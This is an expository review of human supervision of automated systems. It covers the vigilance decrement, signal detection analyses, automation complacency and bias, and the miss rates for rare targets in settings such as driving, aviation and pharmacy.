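# Vigilance and situation awareness in human supervision of automated systems

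## What a person supervising from on the loop has to do

Many automated systems act without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. Pilots watch autopilots, control-room operators watch power stations that adjust themselves, and drivers watch cars that steer and brake. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person sets goals for the system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. A person who supervises this way is "on the loop".

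Supervising from on the loop requires vigilance and situation awareness, which people struggle to maintain for long, though the job can look easy because nothing goes wrong on most days. Vigilance is sustained attention to a source of information in order to detect rare and unpredictable events. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Experiments on vigilance go back to the 1940s, and they matter outside psychology because many safety arrangements rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes.

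### From supervising staff to supervising machines

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces the phrase "supervisory control" to Roethlisberger and Dickson, who used it in 1934 for the way a production team divides work among people. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to apply the idea to machines. In an early example, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied operators who direct partly autonomous undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance.

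A manager gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a lift operator as the simplest case: the doors close automatically, but the operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". For larger systems, they describe a cycle of five activities. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals.

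Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer senses the world, acts on it and responds to the result, with only general authorization from the supervisor. The broad sense also includes computers that only process data for a person, or that turn a person's commands into detailed actions without checking the outcome. The hard problems of supervision arise mostly in the strict sense, because the computer can keep acting after it has gone wrong.

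### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating, and measures again, so information runs from sensor to controller to heater and back to the sensor. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found one of the earliest uses of the metaphor in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Its inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, described a computer directing the planes while the human controller "could be left out of the loop".

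Driving illustrates the difference between being in, on, and out of the loop. A driver who steers and works the pedals is in the loop, because the car goes nowhere without the driver's action. A driver whose car proposes each lane change and waits for confirmation is also in the loop, at least for lane changes. If the car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel, the driver is on the loop. If the driver falls asleep and the car carries on, the driver is out of the loop. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, notes that some Tesla drivers have done this.

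Whether the sleeping driver is on the loop depends on the definition. Some definitions concern the machine and its rules of use, and others concern what the person is doing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the first kind. It defines a robotic weapon as in-the-loop if it can fire only on a human command, on-the-loop if it can fire by itself under an operator who can override it, and out-of-the-loop if it needs no human input. The US Defense Department's counterpart to on-the-loop is "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Merat and colleagues instead define the terms by the driver's conduct. A driver on the loop has given up physical control but is still monitoring the situation, and a driver who stops monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

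Here, "on the loop" refers to the role of a person who monitors a system that acts without approval and who can stop or correct it. A person can hold this role without actually performing it, and a manufacturer cannot prevent this by design alone. Similarly, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop.

Outside engineering, the metaphor is used more loosely. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" is promising news. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that this everyday sense has spread into talk about automated decisions, so that "human in the loop" suggests control when the person may only be receiving information. They would drop the metaphor for decision software altogether, because such software usually doesn't feed outcomes back into its inputs. The metaphor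 still fits a car or a gun that senses the effects of its own actions, but even there, a person is part of the control loop only if they can change what happens as well as receive information about it.

### How much of the task the machine takes

In, on and out of the loop are coarse categories, and engineers often speak instead of levels of automation, which describe how a task is divided between machine and person. The best-known scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. Wilson and colleagues observe that the levels in between differ mostly in sequence and initiative, such as whether the machine waits for an instruction before acting or acts unless someone stops it. Moving from in the loop to on the loop means switching from the first arrangement to the second.

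A single scale of automation doesn't show which stages of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over any of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A car that beeps when it drifts out of lane automates the first two stages of steering and leaves the rest to the driver, while a lane-centring car automates all four. Tasks are also nested. Merat and colleagues distinguish moment-to-moment steering and braking, manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the choice of route, each with its own loop and timescale. A driver may therefore be on the loop for steering and fully in the loop for navigation at the same time.

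### Four steps, each of which can fail

Suppose the lane-centring car comes to roadworks. The old lane markings are still visible, and the car follows them toward a concrete barrier 150 metres ahead. At 108 kilometres an hour it covers 30 metres a second, so the driver has five seconds before it hits the barrier.

The driver must first notice that something is wrong, perhaps from a slight drift toward the cones, and then understand that the car is tracking the wrong line and will not correct itself. Next, the driver must choose whether to brake, steer or do both, depending on who is in the neighbouring lane and how close the traffic behind is. Finally, the driver must take the wheel and carry out the choice before the car reaches the barrier. These four steps divide the supervisor's work more finely than the five-part cycle of 1984. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan himself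 lists diagnosis separately from monitoring and intervening. Splitting intervention into a choice and an action is useful because people can choose well and still act too late.

A chain is harder to complete than any of its links. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole succeeds

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

of the time, or about 66%. One failure in three gets through, although nobody did badly at anything. Raising each step to 95% brings the whole to 81%, and a supervisor who is to catch 99% of failures needs about 99.75% at every step. Excellence at three steps does not rescue a poor fourth, either: with three steps at 99% and one at 50%, the whole comes to about 49%.

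The steps are not independent, and 66% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real supervisor. If researchers tested each step separately, for example by pointing out the fault to drivers and seeing whether they could diagnose it, and found a 90% success rate for each, the combined rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It would be 60% if the four kinds of failure always happened on different occasions, and 90% if they always happened on the same ones. Some overlap between the failures seems likely. A driver who has been following the traffic tends to notice a fault early and also to know what is in the next lane, while a drowsy driver does badly at every step.

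Limited time could instead push the true rate below even 60%, because all four steps have to fit within it. A driver who has five seconds and takes four to notice the fault has one second left for the rest. Separate tests that show people the fault at the start will therefore overestimate how well they do the later steps. An extreme case is the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotic-warfare expert Peter Singer, who puts the operator's time to override it at half a second, which leaves hardly any time to understand the situation or choose what to do.

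The supervisor needs fewer steps before acting if the system has a safe state that anyone can trigger. With a factory robot that has a stop button, for example, the supervisor can press the button on suspicion alone and work out the cause later. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and it is doubtful that a car in fast traffic has one.

### Where vigilance and situation awareness come in

Noticing is the step that depends most on vigilance. The supervisor has to be paying attention when a rare sign appears, and detection tends to worsen the longer a watch goes on. Understanding depends on situation awareness, and so does much of choosing, since a good response requires projecting what the car, the barrier and the other traffic will do next. Acting depends on practised skill, the means to override the machine and the time remaining.

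The division is not clean, because noticing often requires situation awareness too. A person must expect an event to notice that it has failed to happen. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, gives the example of someone supervising a coffee maker overnight. They would need to know what state it was in, which state should come next and what might prevent the change. Without that knowledge, they could not tell a machine that had silently failed to move on from one that was working. Barshi thinks a similar problem contributed to the loss of Korean Airlines flight 007, shot down in 1983, because the pilots probably did not recognise that their autopilot had stayed in "heading mode" instead of switching to "navigation mode".

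Paying attention does not guarantee understanding either. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students who were familiar with drones recordings of simulated missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and displayed their reasons. The students' only task was to watch and describe what was happening, yet 83% could not understand or validate all the events that occurred at the same time. The exact percentage should not carry much weight, because the exercise was small and used an early version of the display, which the researchers then simplified. Sheridan and Hennessy had already written in 1984 that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once.

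### Dependable control

A supervisor who catches two out of three failures is worth having, but relying on a supervisor requires a stricter standard, called dependable control here. It means the supervisor can notice, understand and correct consequential failures in time, at a high rate that is known in advance.

Part of this is familiar from work on "meaningful human control" of weapons. According to the National Academies' summary, Boardman and Butcher concluded for a NATO working group in 2019 that a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. These are conditions for having any control at all, and dependability adds a numerical requirement that applies to the whole chain.

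The share of failures a supervisor has to catch depends on the machine and the harm it can do. If a system fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours, a supervisor who catches 66% of the failures misses one about every 2,900 hours, while a supervisor who catches 99% misses one every 100,000 hours. Missing one every 2,900 hours might be tolerable for a warehouse robot that drops boxes, but it would not be for an airliner.

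People tend to overlook the need to know a supervisor's reliability in advance. When failures are rare, a good record is weak evidence of reliability. A supervisor who catches 66% of failures on average still has more than a one-in-four chance of catching three out of three. Showing with 95% confidence that someone catches at least 99% would take about 300 failures without a miss, and few organisations would want to collect those in live operation. They can stage failures in a simulator, but people who expect a fault may watch differently than they would during routine work.

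### Why designers keep a person there

The oldest reason for keeping a human supervisor is that designers can't foresee everything. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that for most complex processes the human supervisor was far better in nonroutine circumstances than any computer-based controller of the time, partly because nobody could write down the equations and goals for such circumstances. This argument has weakened, because systems that learn from data don't need the equations written down. But people still worry that a system will meet conditions unlike those it was built or trained for, and the National Academies describe many machine-learning systems as especially brittle in such conditions.

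Accountability is another reason to have a human supervisor. Human Rights Watch argues that if a weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, it would be hard and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and nobody can punish the robot. A human supervisor is someone to whom the law can apply, and some legal rules now require one. The National Academies observe that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and that they work more effectively when they are highly engaged. But moving a person from operating a system to monitoring it usually gives them less to do, which works against that engagement.

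People who distrust automated decisions want assurance before they accept them, and Wilson and colleagues find that a human in the loop is one of the remedies developers offer most often. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system look safe without any evidence that the person has an effect.

These reasons require very different things of the supervisor. Someone can be available to take the blame, or can reassure the public by sitting at the console, without being able to catch a failure. Only the argument from unforeseen conditions depends on all four steps working. They also have to work in the least favourable cases, because the supervisor has never practised for a failure that no designer anticipated, and the display may be unable to show it.

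## Vigilance and why it declines

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. The operators were well trained and had obvious reasons to do well, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied ships, according to the National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why operators' performance declined, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). His experiments began the systematic study of vigilance.

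### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a task that reproduced the monotony of a radar watch but little else about it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both can be right if all the skips in each half-hour occurred within a 20-minute period. At either rate, at least 99% of the steps were ordinary.

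Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Over a two-hour watch, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly until the end. Observers who had the break recovered completely. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. The term also covers slower responses to signals that people still detect.

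Mackworth also tried to raise the observers' effort. In one condition, they had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came. In another condition, he told observers that after an hour a second display would show an aircraft entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the telephone call, like the break, as an interruption, and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

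Later experiments mostly found a decline of the same shape, but its size varied. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. The pooled results showed almost no relationship to time on watch until he grouped the studies by how well people detected signals early in the watch. The grouped results showed an average decline of 10 percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Tasks that kept the eyes moving, such as following a sweeping clock hand, produced much larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

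Teichner's average is rough because few of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the signals before the watch began. He used the best score from the first 30 minutes instead. That score is partly luck, so using it overstates the later loss, but any decline before the first measurement is missed, which understates the loss.

The detection rate matters as well as its decline. Klein and Feltmate reproduce detection curves from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from near 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it began at roughly 70% and ended slightly above 50%. People in those two experiments missed about three signals in ten before any decline, which would be too many for most jobs that rely on a supervisor.

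### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

An observer who misses a skip may have been unable to tell it from an ordinary step, or may have half-noticed it and kept quiet. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that isn't there. Psychologists began applying the theory to vigilance in the early 1960s.

The theory assumes that every event, signal or not, gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Ordinary events give little on average and signals give more, but both vary from one occasion to the next, and the two ranges overlap. If each follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence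 the observer wants before reporting a signal. Researchers calculate sensitivity from the two rates they can observe:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the centre of a bell curve.

Suppose that at the start of a watch an observer reports 80% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary events. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.49. An hour later the observer reports only 60% of the signals. If false alarms have fallen to about 1.3%, d′ is still 2.49, so the observer can tell signals from ordinary events as well as before but now needs more evidence before reporting a signal. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has dropped to about 1.90, and the observer has become worse at telling the two apart.

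The observer's attention might also lapse completely at times. Someone who performs as well as at the start three-quarters of the time and daydreams the rest will also report 60% of the signals, with a false-alarm rate of 3.75%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.03 and a somewhat stricter criterion, although neither changed while the observer was paying attention.

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Criterion (standard deviations above the centre of the background curve) |
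|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 | 2.23 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| No attention for a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 | 1.78 |

The difference matters when choosing how to help the observer. Making signals clearer should help when sensitivity is poor, and changing the penalties for misses and false alarms can shift the observer's criterion, but both may do little for someone who has stopped looking.

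A strict criterion can be a sensible response to rare signals. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best one. It uses β, which is how many times likelier the evidence has to be with a signal than without one before the observer should report it:

β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If one event in 150 is a signal, the first ratio is 149. An observer with a d′ of 2.49 who cares equally about both kinds of error should set β at 149, and will catch only about 22% of the signals. If missing a signal is so much worse than a false alarm that the second ratio is 1/149, the observer should set β at 1. That catches 89% of the signals but produces about 16 false alarms for each signal, and few workplaces would tolerate so many needless interventions.

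Some of the decrement may occur because observers learn how rare signals are. Practice sessions usually contain many signals in a short time, so people start the real watch expecting too many. In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. Observers at first reported more signals than there were, then reduced their reports toward the true number. Gawron adds that newly trained operators' performance declined less if their training had contained few signals.

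### What changes during a watch

The first experiments to use the theory had conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963, and again in 1965, that observers adopted a stricter criterion but their sensitivity did not fall. Also in 1963, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch a moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that sensitivity fell. By 1977, John Swets, one of the theory's developers, had reviewed several dozen experiments. According to Klein and Feltmate, he concluded that a stricter criterion was the consistent result and often explained the entire loss of detections. Where sensitivity fell, the drop was about 20%.

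In 1979, Raja Parasuraman sorted vigilance tasks by event rate and by what the observer had to compare, to find what the experiments with falling sensitivity had in common. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgment is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer must compare the event with a remembered standard, as when both lights are dimmer than usual. He found that sensitivity had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate, and not in all of those.

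Parasuraman then tested the pattern with sounds. Some people listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise, which is a simultaneous task, and others for a slight increase in the loudness of a repeated tone, which is a successive one. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for three periods of 15 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that people had become stricter about what they counted as a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at the faster rate. In a second experiment, which used lights, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task. Supervising machines often involves successive comparisons. For example, an operator who has to notice that a pump is louder than usual must compare it with the sound they remember.

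See and colleagues (1995) reached a broader conclusion in a meta-analysis, which pools earlier results statistically. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, they found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority. The average effect size was 0.73, where 1 is a drop as large as the typical random variation in the scores. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. In successive tasks with physical signals such as brightness or loudness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1 at the fastest. In simultaneous tasks with letters or digits it rose to about 0.5. In the other two combinations it shrank slightly as events came faster.

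Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss came from how researchers calculate it. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. When observers adopt a stricter criterion, hits fall, but false alarms are too close to zero to fall measurably, so the calculated d′ falls. For example, an observer with a true d′ of 3.5 might have hits drop from 79% to 62% only because the criterion has moved. The true false-alarm rate would drop from about 0.35% to 0.07%, but with 100 ordinary events in each period, the observer would most likely make no false alarms in either. A researcher who substitutes the same small number for zero both times would then calculate a drop in d′ of 0.5.

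To test their argument, Thomson and his co-authors asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only the responses to four-legged animals and other animals, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer fell.

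Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical and methodological faults, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored large parts of the literature. But Teichner had already rejected signal detection measures for vigilance data in 1972, partly because of the same worry about false alarms. The 1995 meta-analysis could not correct for a problem that most of its source studies hadn't considered, so its average probably overstates the loss.

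More recent work has tried to estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses together by varying the strength of the signal and fitting a curve to people's responses. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used this method and found evidence that all three had worsened. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that later studies using it found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it is a mistake to deny that sensitivity ever falls, and want Parasuraman's sorting of tasks repeated with methods that avoid the false-alarm problem. Until then, the stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the decrement, and a true loss of sensitivity is most plausible in fast, demanding tasks.

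### Competing explanations

Signal detection theory describes the decline but does not explain it. One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. Warm, Dember and Hancock defended this view in a 1996 chapter, where they called the idea of underload "a myth". As Gawron reports, they cited experiments in which people found vigilance tasks mentally demanding and frustrating. If they are right, performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks, and several experiments have found this. Going without sleep also makes the decline worse.

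The opposite explanation is that the task demands too little. The observer gets bored, starts responding mindlessly, and thinks about other things. In one experiment, people reported more off-task thoughts as the watch went on. In others, people did better when the task was more engaging or varied, and some did better on a simple task when they also had a second one to do. The depletion theory does not predict that extra work will help.

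Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that vigilance declines because people lose control over their attention, even though their mental resources stay constant. In their theory, the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on a task takes control. As that control weakens over time, a growing share of these resources goes to unrelated thoughts. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds some initial support for the theory but notes that few researchers have tested it and that its explanation of why control weakens remains abstract.

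One explanation for the decline in vigilance is the opportunity-cost model, which Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013. In this model, people weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the other things they could be doing with the same mental capacity, usually without being aware of it. An uneventful watch offers little reward, so the alternatives become increasingly attractive and attention moves to them.

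Experiments that vary difficulty have not shown whether the depletion or underload theory is right, partly because "difficulty" can mean different things. Making a signal fainter tends to steepen the decline, as the depletion theory predicts, while making the task more varied can reduce it, as the underload theory predicts. Both could be right if people do best at a moderate level of demand. A 2022 study found a marked decline at low and high mental load and none in between, but later work has not always reproduced this.

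Sudden recoveries are more informative. Mackworth's observers improved sharply when the telephone message came an hour into the watch, which is hard to explain if they had run out of a mental resource. Depletion could still account for the improvement if people keep a reserve. Christie and Schrater suggested in 2015 that the brain might draw on stored glycogen for short bursts of effort when the reward justifies it, though this needs much more testing. The opportunity-cost model doesn't easily explain why rewards during a watch have improved performance only briefly. If the decline were only a matter of incentives, a large enough reward should have a more lasting effect.

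Some animals show a similar decline. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over three periods of roughly four minutes, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. In a follow-up, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Human daydreaming is therefore unlikely to fully explain the decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting sounds for at least 120 hours, possibly because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time.

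Neither of the 2025 reviews settles on a single theory. Klein and Feltmate expect that several causes operate together, to degrees that vary by situation. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, suspect a biological limit, because even experienced meditators eventually decline, and caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decrement without eliminating it. They acknowledge that the evidence does not establish a hard limit. The theories differ on whether a watch should be made easier or more absorbing, but all of them predict that a person who must monitor an uneventful display for hours will have trouble.

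### From the laboratory to the workplace

Peter Hancock, who co-wrote the 1996 chapter on depletion, argued in 2013 that the decrement is largely "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters impose a dull task on people who did not choose it and cannot change it, so the decline in performance reflects the design of the experiment more than any general weakness in human attention.

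Several findings fit Hancock's case. People do better when they control the pace of the task. Most experiments used people with little practice, and Teichner cited two studies in which practice considerably reduced the share of missed signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which people showed little or no decline over several hours, although they still missed signals. Real operators also take breaks, talk to colleagues and switch between tasks, which participants in a clock test cannot do.

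Casner and Schooler (2015) observed airline pilots during routine monitoring in the cockpit. The pilots' monitoring did not deteriorate over long periods, a result Hancock might have expected. But other tasks kept interrupting them, and they then missed things. When nothing interrupted them, they reported a great deal of mind-wandering. They often saved it for moments when their monitoring would not obviously suffer, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Steady performance over time therefore does not prove good supervision, because a person can miss the same share of events in the first hour as in the fifth.

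The main reply to Hancock is that automation makes real jobs more like the laboratory task. Once instruments do the detecting and controlling, the person is left to watch for malfunctions and unusual events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time, and reports similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Other tasks interrupted the pilots' monitoring, and a designer who automates those too will leave more time for the mind to wander.

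Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of occupational research that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. They say that time on task alone often accounted for most of the variation in performance. This is an overstatement, because the statistic they rely on, partial eta squared, leaves out variation due to other factors, which can include stable differences between people. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, but they call passive monitoring "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture". They expect the problem to grow as radiologists and other specialists move from finding abnormalities themselves to checking an AI system's findings.

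The clock test was in some respects easier than supervising a real machine. Mackworth's observers saw about 12 signals in half an hour and knew what a signal looked like. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer. Someone who works 40 hours a week with a machine that fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours will wait about six months, on average, for a failure. That failure may look like nothing they have seen before, and months of faultless operation give them reasons to check less often.

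## Watching a system that is almost always right

A pharmacist reads every label that a dispensing machine prints before the bottle goes to a patient. The machine mislabels one bottle in 10,000, and she reads 200 labels a day, so she sees a wrong label about once every 50 working days. All her other checks confirm that the machine was right.

That experience changes how she checks. Reading labels takes time from other work, such as answering patients' questions, where her effort has visible results. She comes to expect a correct label and needs more evidence before she notices a wrong one. After a few thousand labels, she may press "accept" before she has finished reading, even if she isn't tired or careless. A more accurate machine makes her checking worse because wrong labels become rarer, but patients may still be safer overall if the machine improves by more than her checking declines.

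### Complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Researchers use "automation complacency" to mean checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. The pharmacist who skims the labels because the machine has been right for weeks is an example. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes another, from the carmaker Tesla. The company's president, Jon McNeill, tried its Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

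Automation bias is relying on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can affect even someone who examines the evidence carefully. The pharmacist might read a label closely, think the dose looks high, and hand over the bottle anyway because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues call this an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. They also describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, and so believed that hundreds of postmasters had stolen money.

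The terms overlap in practice. Kahn and colleagues include reduced monitoring in their definition of automation bias, and when someone misses a failure, an observer often can't tell whether they ignored the display or deferred to it. The remedy depends on which happened, because making people look more often does little good if they then discount what they see.

The vigilance decrement doesn't require trust in a machine. The wartime radar operators had no automatic detector to rely on, and they still missed more blips as the watch went on. A lunch break should help a pharmacist whose attention has faded, but it is unlikely to reduce complacency that comes from knowing the machine's record. News that the machine mislabelled a bottle yesterday should do more to reduce complacency than to restore attention.

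Attention can fade in an automated car for the same reason. In a simulator experiment, 60 licensed drivers spent 40 minutes in a car that steered itself along a straight, foggy road at 60 miles an hour. They passed a stopped car every two or four seconds. About one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into their lane, and the drivers' only job was to press a button when they saw one. Detection dropped after the first ten minutes. By the end it had fallen by 6% to 20% across conditions that varied how often cars appeared and whether drivers knew which side to watch, though the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

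Complacency is an unlikely explanation for that decline, because the drivers knew that the car's automation could not detect these hazards. They did become stricter about what they reported, perhaps because hazards had been almost twice as common in the practice drive. The experiment was much busier than real supervision. A driver met 8 or 16 dangerous cars every ten minutes, while a real car might go months without a failure, so its driver would have plenty of time to learn to trust it.

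### Steady automation and changing automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in two experiments, working through four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The person had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed.

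Some people supervised an automated routine that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, the routine alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. People with the constant routine caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the changing routine caught about four in five. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the other experiment, people had only the monitoring to do, and they were very efficient at catching malfunctions that the automation missed, however reliable it was. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when other work competed for their attention. This fits the pharmacist with patients waiting at the counter and a driver with a phone. It fits less well with a guard in an empty control room, who is distracted mainly by their own thoughts.

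The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, although the result is often taken to mean that people check automation less when it is more reliable. Some of the people with steady automation had a version that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so it was far from almost always right. Steady reliability may have let people settle into a routine, while changes in reliability may have prompted the others to check again.

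Even the better version missed one malfunction in eight, so people had many chances to learn that it was fallible. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by using automation that failed only once. When people also had the manual tasks to do, about half of them noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session than early. Most of those who had only the automated system to watch noticed it. Because each person had only one failure to detect, the experiment cannot show how reliably any of them would detect failures over many occurrences.

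Reliance on automation can fall over time. In a later simulation, 131 students supervised four drones for two hours, with automation that recommended an answer to each surveillance question. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for some students and about 87% for others. Accuracy on the harder questions fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable automation, and students accepted its recommendations on those questions less often as time went on. Since they had to answer every question, they could compare the recommendation with the picture in front of them, whereas someone watching a gauge that the automation is supposed to monitor can stop looking at it.

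### Rare targets

A machine's failures are rare targets, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when no machine is helping them. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches like those done by radiologists and airport screeners. In one simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

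*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players detected 92% of appearances of items that were present in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of appearances of the 30 items that were present in fewer than 0.15% (Medical Xpress, 2013). Some players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like, so it is less certain that rarity itself caused the misses. However, a supervisor waiting for an unfamiliar failure may not know what it looks like either.

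*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare, appearing in at most 30% of displays, with searches where they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 times the typical spread of scores. Their sensitivity showed no reliable change.

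Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the average shift is less certain, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare targets also appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, and even 2% is 200 times the rate at which the pharmacist sees a wrong label.

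The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that such feedback strengthens the expectation of finding nothing, because most of it confirms that nothing was there. Supervising a reliable machine may have a similar effect. Every time the pharmacist accepts a label and no complaint follows, her decision looks correct. But a wrong label may also bring no complaint, at least for a while, so her experience can make both the machine and her own checking seem better than they are.

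Some misses come more from responding too soon than from failing to see the target. People who have answered "nothing there" many times in a row can give that answer before they have finished looking. In one laboratory search task, observers caught such mistakes when they had a chance to correct their last response. This helps when the error can still be fixed, as when a pharmacist can call a patient back, but not when someone has just approved the deletion of a database.

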